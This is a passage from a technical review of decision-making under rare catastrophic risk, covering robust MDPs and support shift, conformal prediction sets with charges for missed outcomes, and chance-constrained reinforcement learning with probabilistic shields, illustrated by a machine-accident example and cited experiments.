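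Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that planning against the worst model in a total variation set never takes more samples than ordinary planning, up to logarithmic factors, and sometimes takes fewer. This is partly because the worst model can send a fraction ρ of the probability to the worst state from anywhere. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case values of any two states therefore differ by at most 1/ρ, and values in a narrower range are easier to estimate. For sets defined by the χ² divergence, another common measure, planning can take about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as for an ordinary MDP, which is 100 times as many for γ = 0.99. All these results assume a sampler that can start from any state.

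### States that the learner never visits

Most learners have no such sampler. They collect data by acting, so they see only the states their actions lead to. Lu and colleagues show that this can make robust planning impossible, however long the learner keeps collecting data. They call this "the curse of support shift" because the worst model assigns probability to states outside the support of the training environment.

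The example has a good state, with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, with a reward of 0. A run lasts three steps and starts in the good state. In the training environment, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one of two actions returns to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The environment has two versions that differ only in which action is better.

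The robust planner uses a total variation set of radius ρ, so the worst case moves probability ρ from the good state to the bad one. Choosing the wrong action in the bad state then lowers the robust value by ρ·(p − q). But the training data never include the bad state and are identical in both versions of the problem, so the learner can only guess which action is right there.

Lu and colleagues measure a learner's performance by its regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best robust policy over K runs. If a learning method succeeds, its regret grows more slowly than K, so the average shortfall tends to zero. But in a lengthened example with runs of H steps, every method has regret of the order of ρHK in at least one version, so the average shortfall does not tend to zero. A very small chance of reaching the bad state in training, such as 2^(−H), makes little difference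 because the learner would need exponentially many runs to see that state often enough.

The same would happen with the machine if an operator had to choose between two emergency procedures after an accident. The operator could not learn which procedure was better from any number of uneventful steps, although the lower value of running the machine would depend on it.

To remove the difficulty, Lu and colleagues assume that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. Since rewards in their setting are never negative, this means that some state is as bad as possible. The worst case sends its probability ρ there, where it contributes nothing. The remaining probability, 1 − ρ, stays on outcomes that the training environment can produce. For any value function V with a minimum of zero, they prove that

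min over the total variation set of E[V] = (1 − ρ) · min over the ratio set of E[V],

where the ratio set contains the distributions that raise no training probability by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). This is the kind of set that excludes unseen outcomes. It is safe here because the factor 1 − ρ already accounts for them. The learner needs no data from the worst state because it already knows its value.

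With this assumption, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best robust value after a number of runs of the order of

min(H, 1/ρ)·H²·S·A/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

One way to satisfy the assumption is to have a fail state, which gives no reward and can never be left. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a similar lower bound for games with several players and adopt the same assumption. They consider it realistic for cases such as a soldier or a hospital patient who may die on any day, and suggest adding a fail state where there is none. Adding a state that nothing leads to changes no values in an ordinary MDP, but it changes the problem in a robust MDP because the worst case can send probability there. If the two-state example gains a fail state, the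 worst case sends its probability to that state instead of to the bad state. The choice of action in the bad state then no longer affects the robust value of the starting state, so the learner doesn't need to learn about the bad state, but only because the unseen outcome is assumed to have no reward and no way out.

The machine also fits this scheme if L = 10,000 is treated as a loss of 100 per step. Adding 100 to every reward makes "broken" a fail state with a reward of zero and gives a running machine 101 per step. The radius of 0.003 then acts as extra discounting, and the lower value is 101/(1 − 0.99·0.997), or about 7,787. Subtracting the 10,000 that the shift added gives −2,213 again.

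In the original units, with a lowest value of u instead of zero, the identity becomes

min over the total variation set of E[V] = (1 − ρ) · min over the ratio set of E[V] + ρ·u.

This applies the earlier bound from a cap and a worst value to a single step, with ρ as the cap. If the list of states is finite, a worst value always exists. If losses are heavy-tailed and unbounded, the lower value can be minus infinity even for a small KL set around the true model.

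### Whether worst cases are too pessimistic

Critics object that the worst model is rarely believable. In the machine's worst model, an accident happens every 333 steps on average, and 1,000 steps without an accident would have a probability of only 5%. A planner that acted on this model would run the machine only if L were below about 337, although running it is worthwhile for L up to about 10,100. With L = 1,000, the machine's true value is about 89, but its lower value is −152, so the planner would leave it off.

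A defender can reply that the lower value is a bound rather than a forecast, and the gap between −152 and 100 correctly shows that 1,000 steps are too few to settle the question. But the planner still has to choose, and its choice can depend on assumptions that have little to do with the data. Suppose the engineer puts a total variation set of radius 0.003 around every action, including leaving the machine off. For L = 10,000, the lower value of "off" is −2,290 and that of running is −2,213, so the robust planner runs the machine. Both options carry the same assumed risk of an accident, and they differ only in the reward of 1 per step. To get a sensible comparison, the engineer has to specify that a machine without power cannot have this accident.

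Using a rectangular set makes the lower value further pessimistic. Suppose that one job succeeds with an unknown probability θ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next succeeds with probability 1 − θ. The expected number of successes is 1 for every θ. A rectangular set lets the two probabilities vary separately between 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a lower value of 0.8 and an upper value of 1.2. Pérez notes that less rectangular sets give less conservative values but make the computation harder. With no restriction on the set, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

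Engineers can recover much of the lost precision if they know how the probabilities depend on one another. The simplest method is to pool data. If ten machines share one accident probability and together run for 10,000 steps without an accident, the limit falls from 0.003 to about 0.0003. The lower value for L = 10,000 then rises from −2,213 to −191.

Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to transitions whose probabilities differ but depend on the same parameters. In one of their examples, a rover on Mars communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of successful communication varies with the rover's position, but it is a known combination of the two channels' reliabilities. Each transition's confidence interval therefore limits which pairs of reliabilities are possible. Schnitzer and colleagues keep only the pairs that satisfy all the limits and use them to narrow every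 interval.

They compared the resulting bounds with those from ordinary intervals, which already pooled the data for transitions with identical formulas. Both used the same 100,000 simulated runs and 99.9% confidence. In the smallest rover problem, the bounds on the probability of success narrowed from [0, 0.797] to [0.488, 0.515], and the calculation took 115 seconds instead of 92. In a betting game, the bounds on the expected reward narrowed from [17.5, 263] to [56.5, 65.5]. A more precise method, which lets the parameters vary only between state-action pairs, exceeded its two-hour limit on the rover problem. A cruder method, which limits each parameter separately, sometimes gave worse bounds than ordinary intervals.

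A different approach divides the state into components, such as the separate computers in a network, and learns an uncertainty set for each. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, assume that the components change independently once the current state and action are given. This leaves far fewer probabilities to learn, but the minimum value over the set of possible combinations is hard to compute. They therefore replace that set with a slightly larger one described by linear inequalities. The result is still a valid lower bound, since enlarging a set can only lower the minimum. In seven test problems, using the larger set made no visible difference to the values, while a simpler approximation made them between 8% and 36% worse.

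On an aircraft collision problem, guaranteeing the same performance took 1,000,000 simulated runs with a model that ignored the components, 300,000 with a version that used L1 balls for the components, and 60,000 with their model.

These gains address the complaint about rectangular sets where the assumed structure is correct, but that condition is hard to meet for rare catastrophes. If two machines each fail independently with probability 0.001 per step, the probability that both fail in the same step is one in a million. But a shared power supply could make a joint failure as likely as a single one. Data on each machine separately would not show whether the failures are linked, and if they are, an uncertainty set built from independent components would exclude the true model.

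Shared parameters carry a similar risk. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues can detect some wrong assumptions, because these can leave no parameter values that satisfy all the limits. If the assumptions are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty set is evidence against them. But the method assumes that any probability the engineer has fixed as a constant is exact. If the engineer's formulas give the accident a probability of zero, that probability is zero in every model in the set, and a record without accidents will never contradict it.

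## The view that outcomes outside the prediction set must be charged for

A robust planner needs an uncertainty set that contains the true model, and a prediction set defines one. If the prediction set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, the true distribution is among those that give the prediction set at least that much probability. The remaining probability, up to α, can fall on any outcome outside the prediction set, and researchers disagree about how much it should count in a decision.

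### How a prediction set gets its guarantee

The common method outlined earlier, which widens a prediction according to its errors on held-out data, is split conformal prediction, the simplest form of conformal prediction. It has five steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts and fit a predictor to one of them.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when outcome y looks unusual in situation x. For a numerical outcome, this could be the distance from the predicted value. For a label, it could be 1 minus the predicted probability.
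3. Compute the scores of the n cases in the other part, the calibration data, and sort them.
4. Let q̂ be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new situation x, put every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂ in the set C(x).

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, for example, q̂ is the 95th smallest score.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is one of the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. A poor predictor makes the sets larger but does not invalidate the guarantee.

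The same calculation gives the minimum number of calibration cases. If k is greater than n, no calibration score is high enough to serve as q̂, so the set must contain every outcome. An α of 0.05 therefore needs at least 19 cases, and an α of 0.0001 needs at least 9,999.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, stress that this coverage is an average over new situations and over the data used to build the set. A decision maker would usually prefer coverage in each situation:

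P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

No method can guarantee this without strong assumptions about the distribution. When situations vary continuously, the data almost never contain the same situation twice, so we can't count how often each outcome occurs in a given situation.

The gap between the two kinds of coverage can be large. Braun and colleagues simulated outcomes whose spread depended on one of eight features and was five times as large in the noisiest situations as in the quietest. With a 90% target, the standard method gave every situation the same interval, which contained nearly 100% of outcomes in the quietest situations but about 66% in the noisiest. On average, true coverage was 9.8 percentage points away from the target.

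To detect such gaps, they train a classifier to predict whether an outcome will fall inside its set. If coverage were 90% everywhere, no classifier could do better than always predicting 90%. With 1,500 test cases, this method estimated the average gap at 9.1 points. An older method, which compares coverage across clusters of similar cases, found a gap of 1.6 points, hardly more than the 1.4 it found for ideal sets with no gap. The new estimate is a lower bound on the true gap, so a low estimate does not rule out a large gap.

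### Two rules for acting on a set

Kiyani and colleagues recommend judging each action by its worst outcome inside the set. If u(a, y) is the utility of action a when the outcome is y, the decision maker chooses

the action a with the largest value of min over y in C(x) of u(a, y).

The max–min rule, which picks the action with the best worst-case utility over the prediction set, is provably optimal for a risk-averse agent who wants a guarantee that "utility will be at least ν". The guarantee must hold with probability 1 − α, and the agent wants ν to be as high as possible on average. This ν, known in finance as the value at risk, is a quantile of the agent's utility. Making the worst outcomes worse does not change it as long as their total probability stays below α, so the agent can ignore outcomes outside the set.

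The proof requires α to be below 0.5 but needs only average coverage, which split conformal prediction provides. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that such an agent loses nothing by working with sets, because even if it knew the full distribution, it could get the best possible result by applying the max–min rule to a suitable set.

Kiyani and colleagues' method for building these sets, risk-averse calibration (RAC), did well in tests. A chest X-ray test compared it with "best response", which takes the action with the highest expected utility under the model's probabilities. Best response resulted in no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. RAC with α = 0.02 reduced this to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a film recommendation test with α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that the user would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, and average utility fell by 15%.

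Wang and Dobriban keep the prediction set but aim to minimize expected loss, which does depend on how bad the outcomes outside the set are. Let ℓ_in be an action's largest loss inside the set and ℓ_out its largest loss outside. If a distribution puts probability m outside the set, the expected loss is at most

(1 − m)·ℓ_in + m·ℓ_out = ℓ_in + m·(ℓ_out − ℓ_in).

The right-hand side is linear in m, and m can be anything from 0 to α. It is therefore largest at m = α if ℓ_out is greater than ℓ_in, and at m = 0 otherwise. Some distribution reaches this limit, namely the one that puts all the inside probability on the worst inside outcome and all the outside probability on the worst outside outcome. So

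worst expected loss = ℓ_in + α·(ℓ_out − ℓ_in)₊,

where (t)₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The last term is the charge for outcomes outside the set. At α = 0 it disappears, which leaves the max–min rule.

The same argument gives a bound in the other direction. If b_in and b_out are the action's smallest losses inside and outside the set, then

best expected loss = b_in − α·(b_in − b_out)₊.

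The true expected loss lies between the two. Suppose that α = 0.05 and that two actions have the losses below, which depend only on whether the outcome is inside or outside the set.

| Action | Loss inside | Loss outside | Best expected loss | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 51.9 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10.5 |

The max–min rule compares a loss of 2 for A with 10 for B and selects A. With the charge, the worst expected losses are 51.9 for A and 10.5 for B, so B is better. These losses are equal when 2 + 998α = 10 + 10α, so the preference switches from A to B as α rises past about 0.008.

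Lowering α until the set includes the outcome that causes the loss of 1,000, as a supporter of the max–min rule might suggest, would make the rule assign A the full loss, as if that outcome were certain. As α falls, the catastrophe therefore goes from having no effect on the evaluation of A to determining it entirely. The charge instead weights the loss by a probability, as an expected loss should.

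The formula also uses the worst-case loss inside the set, ℓ_in, because a prediction set gives no probabilities for the outcomes it contains. An engineer who trusts the model's probabilities inside the set could replace ℓ_in with the model's average loss there. This would give the earlier bound from a cap and a worst value, with α as the cap.

### Building sets with the charge in mind

A prediction set built without regard to losses may be a poor basis for a decision. Wang and Dobriban therefore choose the set and the action together, in a method called risk-optimal conformal prediction (ROCP).

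Suppose first that the set must have coverage t in a given situation. For each action, the method uses the model to find the loss Q that the action stays within with probability t. It also takes the action's largest possible loss, M. It then selects the action with the smallest value of

t·Q + (1 − t)·M,

and puts into the set every outcome for which that action's loss is at most Q. The set therefore contains the outcomes that the action handles well, which need not be the most probable ones.

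Coverage can also differ between situations as long as it averages at least 1 − α. ROCP sets a reward β for each unit of coverage and, in each situation, chooses the coverage t that minimizes the worst expected loss minus β·t. Situations where raising coverage adds little to the worst expected loss therefore get more of it. ROCP then uses calibration data to find the smallest β that gives the required average coverage, and selects the action with the lowest worst expected loss on the resulting set.

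Wang and Dobriban expect the decisions to be nearly optimal only when the model's estimates are good.

### Chest X-rays and a driving task

Their main experiment repeats the X-ray test from Kiyani and colleagues. The labels are normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity, and the actions are no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. They used 70% of the images for training, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They compared ROCP with RAC and with best response on recalibrated probabilities. They also built prediction sets with three standard conformal methods and applied both action rules to each.

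With the original losses, which run from 0 to 10, the two action rules gave nearly identical results on the standard conformal sets. ROCP had a slightly higher average loss than RAC but made fewer critical mistakes, meaning choices of the worst possible action for the patient's true condition. Best response had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes.

Wang and Dobriban then multiplied the losses from serious mismatches by ten. For example, the loss from taking no action on a COVID-19 patient rose to 100, while the loss from further testing stayed at 2. As α increased, RAC's average loss rose sharply, while ROCP's remained stable and almost matched that of best response. ROCP also made almost no critical mistakes. On the standard sets, charging for outcomes outside the set gave lower average losses than the max–min rule whenever α was 0.05 or more.

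The loss tables show the reason for the difference. If the set contains a single label, the max–min rule selects the best action for that label, while the charge favours further testing once α is large enough. The table gives the α at which the choice changes.

| Only label in the set | Max–min action | Switch to testing, original losses | Switch to testing, tenfold losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No action | 0.6 | 0.06 |
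| Pneumonia | Antibiotics | 0.6 | 0.045 |
| COVID-19 | Quarantine | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The charge cannot change these decisions at any α a doctor would accept with the original losses, but it changes them at ordinary values of α with the tenfold losses.

The other experiment is a toy driving task based on photographs from a driving dataset. An object detector estimates whether there is a hazard close ahead, to the left or to the right, and the car can keep going, stop or turn either way. The loss is 60 for a collision, 6 for stopping when the road is clear, 2 for stopping when it is blocked, and 3 for a turn, plus 2 if the turn was unnecessary. The experiment again used 20 random splits and the same kinds of baseline.

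ROCP matched or beat every baseline on average loss at all values of α. On the standard sets, the charge improved on the max–min rule once α reached 0.03, and RAC's average loss began to rise at about the same point. Suppose the prediction set includes both a blocked and a clear road ahead, but no hazard at the sides. Turning then has a loss of at most 5 inside the set, and stopping has a loss of at most 6, so the car turns under the max–min rule. But if the set is wrong, the turn could cause a collision, with a loss of 65. The charge raises the figure for turning to 5 + 60α, while the figure for stopping stays at 6, so stopping is better once α exceeds about 0.017.

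These experiments support the charge when the set misses a few percent of cases and the loss from each kind of miss is known. Every missed outcome was a label in the training data, so the experiments did not test outcomes that no one had recorded.

### What the charge requires

The formula requires a list of the outcomes outside the set as well as a finite ℓ_out. If the engineer's only labels are "running" and "jammed", the largest loss outside the set is the loss from a jam, so the charge doesn't cover the accident.

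Adding a label for "anything else" and giving it a very large loss does not necessarily help. When ℓ_out is greater than ℓ_in, the worst expected loss is (1 − α)·ℓ_in + α·ℓ_out. If ℓ_out is the same for every action, it does not affect the ranking, and the best action is still the max–min choice. The large loss protects against an unknown outcome only if the engineer knows which actions would make that outcome less harmful.

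A more technical problem is that Wang and Dobriban's proof that their rule is optimal assumes the prediction set has coverage of at least 1 − α in each situation. They accept that data cannot guarantee this in general, and they rely on experiments to show that the rule still works when coverage holds only on average.

The assumption matters most when a few situations are much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose the worst loss outside the set exceeds the worst loss inside by 10 in 95% of situations and by 10,000 in the other 5%. With α = 0.05 in every situation, the average charge is 25.5. But a set with 95% average coverage could miss every time in the dangerous situations and never elsewhere, and the average extra loss could then be 500, about 20 times the charge. The max–min rule avoids this problem because its proof needs only average coverage, but its guarantee does not apply to expected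 loss.

For very rare events, the charge can also be far too high, because α is a limit that the user chooses and not an estimate of how often the set fails. Suppose that the engineer must decide whether to run the machine for one more step, using a prediction set that contains only "still running". The step earns 1, and an accident would cost 0.99·L after discounting. The worst expected loss is therefore

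−1 + α·0.99·L,

compared with 0 for leaving the machine off. With α = 0.05, running is worthwhile only if L is below about 20, whereas the correct limit is about 10,100. The charge treats the accident as 500 times as probable as it is.

A smaller α would give a better answer, but it needs more data. If all 1,000 recorded steps are used for calibration, the smallest α that leaves the accident out of the set is 1/1,001, which raises the limit on L to about 1,010. Even then, the miss rate is guaranteed to be at most α only on average over possible records. If the true accident probability were 0.003, about 5% of records would contain no accident, and a set built from one of those records would have a miss rate three times α.

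### Charging for each outcome as data arrive

Split conformal prediction also depends on exchangeability, which fails when conditions change over time. In *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) adapt the penalty for outcomes outside the prediction set to a series of decisions, where each outcome becomes known after the action.

Their method, Decision-Aware Online Conformal Prediction (DCP), builds on a technique that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. It widens the sets after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. If e is 1 for a miss and 0 for a success, the threshold for entering the set changes by η·(e − α) each time, where η is a fixed step size. After T rounds, the fraction of misses differs from α by at most

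(1/η + max(α, 1 − α)) / T.

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the bound is about 0.1 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. It holds for any sequence of outcomes but applies only to the long-run average. In any one round, the probability of a miss could be much higher or lower than α.

Wang and colleagues therefore replace the single charge with one for each outcome outside the set:

ℓ_in + the sum over y outside C of m_y·(ℓ(a, y) − ℓ_in)₊.

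Here m_y is an estimate of the probability that y occurs and falls outside the set. The method starts from the model's probability and raises or lowers it according to how often y has occurred outside the set.

In each round, DCP considers several sets of different sizes and the best action for each. One version chooses among them by the model's expected loss and another by the formula above. A standard algorithm for combining advice then gives more weight to whichever version has done better so far.

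They tested DCP on four decisions:

- whether to reduce electricity use before a price spike in South Australia
- which consumer complaints to flag for review
- which air-quality warning to issue in Beijing
- how to prepare for flooding on the Mississippi

The target miss rate was 10%. Each unit of missing protection counted nine times as much as a unit of unnecessary protection. The table gives average losses.

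| Decision | Best response | Original charge with ordinary online sets | Corrected action costs, no sets | DCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| Complaints | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.207 | 0.202 |
| Air quality | 2.852 | 3.248 | 2.823 | 2.749 |
| Flooding | 0.834 | 2.849 | 0.823 | 0.769 |

DCP had the lowest loss on all four. But the original charge did worse than best response on three of them, and on flooding its loss was more than three times that of best response.

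The electricity data show one way this can happen. Price spikes occurred 1.8% of the time, so a set that always contained just "normal price" would miss far less often than the 10% target. To reach the target, the ordinary method has to leave "normal price" out of some sets, even when that leaves them empty. The original charge then favours reducing electricity use, usually unnecessarily. These false alarms account for at least 0.077 of the average loss of 0.138.

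When Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary sets but used a separate charge for each outcome, losses fell in all twelve combinations of dataset and cost ratio they tried. This is good evidence that a charge should reflect how often each outcome occurs.

The evidence for using sets at all is weaker. The fourth column of the table shows results for a simpler method, which builds no sets and uses past errors to correct the predicted loss of each action. DCP's loss was 2.6% to 10.4% lower than this method's, but the difference was statistically clear only for electricity prices and complaints. With a lower penalty for missing protection, best response and the simpler method both did slightly better than DCP on air quality.

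Much of DCP's advantage on electricity prices and complaints came from correcting a model that was too pessimistic. The electricity model predicted spikes 4.2% of the time, more than twice their actual frequency, and DCP learned to take fewer precautions. A model that omits an accident is instead too optimistic about it, and DCP would raise the charge for that accident only after one had happened. Until then, each uneventful round would lower any remaining charge, which would approach zero over a long enough record.

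## The view that one should cap the probability of catastrophe

The penalty for outcomes outside a prediction set depends on the largest loss that could occur there, and for some catastrophes nobody can credibly estimate that loss. An engineer can instead leave the loss out of the calculation and set a limit p on the probability of catastrophe. The engineer then rejects every policy whose probability of catastrophe exceeds p and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward from the rest.

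*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) argues for capping the probability of catastrophe because a policy with a high expected payoff can carry an undesirable chance of failure, even where failure is very harmful. Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, also prefer a cap to planning against the worst case. Worst-case planning often makes a controller too cautious, and accepting even a negligible probability of failure can make it less so. A cap also works when losses have no known maximum, because it limits only the probability of catastrophe.

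### Constrained MDPs and chance constraints

A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and requires the expected total cost to stay below a limit. A chance constraint limits the probability of an event, such as ever entering a bad state. The problem is then to

maximize E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …] subject to P(the run reaches a bad state) ≤ p.

A chance constraint of this kind can also be written as a constraint on expected total cost. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this by setting the cost of each step to the probability that it leads to a bad state, and to zero once a run has reached one. The expected total cost is then the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

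Suppose the machine's job takes 1,000 steps. The probability of an accident during the job is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%. With p = 5%, the best policy is to run the machine for 512 steps and then switch it off. Expected reward, not counting the harm from an accident, falls only from 99.0 to 98.5, because discounting makes the later steps worth very little.

This policy depends on how long the machine has been running as well as on its current state. When rewards are discounted and the risk is not, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) allows time-dependent policies for the same reason.

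### Shields

A shield checks each action before the system takes it and blocks those that would break the limit. The 2025 paper traces the idea to 2018 work by Alshiekh and colleagues on systems that must never enter a bad state. In that setting, a shield can block every unsafe policy and allow every safe one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that shields cannot keep these guarantees once some risk is acceptable.

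Suppose the cap p is 10% and a system makes two decisions, each with a risky option that has a 6% chance of catastrophe. Taking one risk is acceptable, but taking both gives an 11.6% chance of catastrophe. A shield that checks each decision separately must either block both risky options, which rules out some safe policies, or allow both, which permits an unsafe one.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a permissive shield. It allows an action if, under the safest continuation, the probability of reaching a bad state within a fixed number of steps is at most θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those closest to the safest. It does not count risks already taken. With θ = 5%, this shield would let the machine run at every step, because the operator could always switch it off one step later. The probability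 of an accident over the whole job would still be 9.5%.

In their experiments, the shield's effect depended heavily on how many steps it looked ahead. In one task, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer had no effect, and 40.1% of runs still ended in an unsafe state. With 100 steps or more, no runs did, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In a task with a gravity well, looking 200 steps ahead instead of 6 reduced unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

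Using worst-case transition probabilities did not always make these shields safer. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of runs under the final policies were unsafe, although θ was 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the shield kept the learner on a familiar route that looked fairly safe, so the learner never explored routes that might have been safer.

### Passing a risk budget from step to step

A shield can control accumulated risk by tracking how much more risk is allowed. The 2025 method assumes known transition probabilities and gives each state a "safety level", the probability of catastrophe still allowed from that state onward. *Robust Shielding* extends the method to an uncertainty set learned from data and calls this quantity a violation budget.

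The engineer first samples every action in every state and builds a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability. The next step is to compute an upper bound β(s) on the probability of reaching a bad state from s, under the safest policy and the worst probabilities in the set. This bound is 1 in a bad state, and in every other state it satisfies

β(s) ≥ min over a of max over P in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ P(s′)·β(s′),

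which is a robust Bellman equation with the probability of catastrophe in place of the value. If β exceeds p in the starting state, the method cannot build a shield.

Otherwise, the run starts with a budget y = p. Along with each action, the system assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state, between β(s′) and 1. The shield allows the action only if

max over P in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ P(s′)·v(s′) ≤ y.

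Once a state occurs, the budget assigned to it becomes the new y. The system may also choose randomly between actions, as long as the average of these worst-case sums is at most y.

By the soundness theorem, if the uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities, every policy the shield allows reaches a bad state with probability at most p. This holds because the expected budget starts at p and never rises, even under the worst probabilities in the set. A bad state has a β of 1, so its budget must also be 1. The probability of reaching a bad state therefore can't exceed the expected budget, which is at most p.

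This theorem holds without any limit on rewards or losses, but a companion theorem on how much reward the shield gives up assumes that every reward lies between −Z and Z. Under that assumption, the best policy under the shield falls short of the best safe policy by at most 2Zε/(1 − γ), where ε shrinks as the bound β and the learned probabilities become more accurate.

For the machine, suppose that p is 5% and that switching off is known to be safe. After 1,000 uneventful steps, the data are consistent with an accident probability of up to about 0.003 per step. The first step of the job reduces the budget from 0.05 to (0.05 − 0.003)/0.997, or about 0.0471. After 17 steps, the remaining budget is smaller than the risk of another step. The true probability of an accident in those 17 steps is only 0.17%, and an engineer who knew the true probabilities could allow 512 steps.

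A shield built from the fitted model would make the opposite error. The model assigns zero probability to an accident, so running the machine uses none of the risk budget and the shield never intervenes.

### Experiments with robust shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method in three simulated environments, with two variants of each. In one, a media player must keep its buffer from emptying without breaking a limit on risky behaviour, such as overusing the fast download option. The others are a grid where squares with bombs count as unsafe, and a version of Pacman. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and built uncertainty sets with 95% confidence.

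They compared robust shields with a shield built from the exact model and another built from point estimates, which treat observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Some robust shields used a known list of possible transitions, while others had to learn the list using an assumed minimum for every positive transition probability.

At small and moderate sample sizes, the shields built from point estimates often exceeded the limit, although the policies they allowed often earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit in the tests but earned less. In the variant of Pacman where moves sometimes go wrong, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty for the method to build a robust shield. With more data, rewards approached those under the exact model.

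This is good evidence that ignoring sampling error can make a shield fail, but weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Four of the six variants allowed a violation probability of 50%, and the strictest limit was 1%. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds. If the true violation probability were 5%, five times the strictest limit, 15 episodes would still show no violations 46% of the time. Even if all 45 episodes across the three seeds showed no violations, the violation probability could be as high as 6.4%, at 95% confidence. The case for the method at small p therefore rests on the theorem.

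The samples also came from a simulator, where trying a dangerous action does no harm. Outside a simulator, nothing protects the system during data collection, so Brorholt and colleagues object to collecting all the data before building the shield. Their method builds a shield from the start and updates it as data arrive, but it still lets the learner try a random action on 5% of steps without checking it against the shield.

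A limit on the probability of catastrophe also cannot help if the model's state leaves out the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm tipped an opaque bottle full of rice. A world model that used only camera images put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used touch made this mistake only once in 50 trials. In another task, the robot had to lift a pan before the wax in it overheated. A safety filter trained only on camera images failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials, while one that also had an infrared camera always succeeded. Both filters acted on their predictions, but ordinary images contain little information about temperature.

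### The price implied by a limit

Even if a system keeps to its limit, its policy may still have a low value. Under the earlier bound from a cap and a worst value, a limit of p still allows a loss of up to p times the gap between an ordinary run and the worst one. If the discount factor represents a 1% chance of a harmless stop at each step, a run of the machine has a 0.98% chance of ending in an accident. The machine therefore meets a 1% limit whether L is 10,000, which makes its value 0.99, or 100,000, which makes its value −881. It fails a 0.5% limit in both cases, and would fail even if an accident caused no loss.

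Choosing p also means choosing a penalty for the catastrophe, or a range of penalties. Suppose the operator can inspect the machine during the 1,000-step job, which makes accidents rarer but interrupts production. The table gives made-up, undiscounted figures for each level of inspection. The reward excludes the loss from an accident.

| Inspections | Expected reward | Probability of an accident | Best choice if an accident costs |
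|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9.5% | less than 200 |
| Few | 935 | 2% | 200 to 5,000 |
| Many | 860 | 0.5% | 5,000 to 75,000 |
| Constant | 560 | 0.1% | 75,000 to 560,000 |
| Machine off | 0 | 0 | more than 560,000 |

Comparing neighbouring rows shows how large the loss from an accident must be to justify the safer policy. For example, moving from few inspections to many reduces the reward by 75 and the probability of an accident by 0.015, which is worthwhile if an accident would reduce the reward by more than 75/0.015 = 5,000.

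With a limit of 1%, the operator would choose many inspections, as would someone who thought an accident cost between 5,000 and 75,000. If the true cost is 1,000,000, choosing many inspections has an expected value of −4,140, and the machine should be off. If the true cost is 1,000, few inspections would be better by 60.

The penalty that the cap implies for an accident becomes exact if the operator can choose at random. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the best policy under a single limit needs at most one random choice, made at the start, between two deterministic policies. Here, the operator would choose few inspections with probability 1/3 and many with probability 2/3, which brings the accident probability to exactly 1% and the expected reward to 885. This mixture is optimal only if the penalty is 5,000, which makes both levels of inspection equally good.

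Mathematicians call this price a Lagrange multiplier, η. Instead of imposing the limit directly, the planner maximizes

E[reward] − η·(P(catastrophe) − p).

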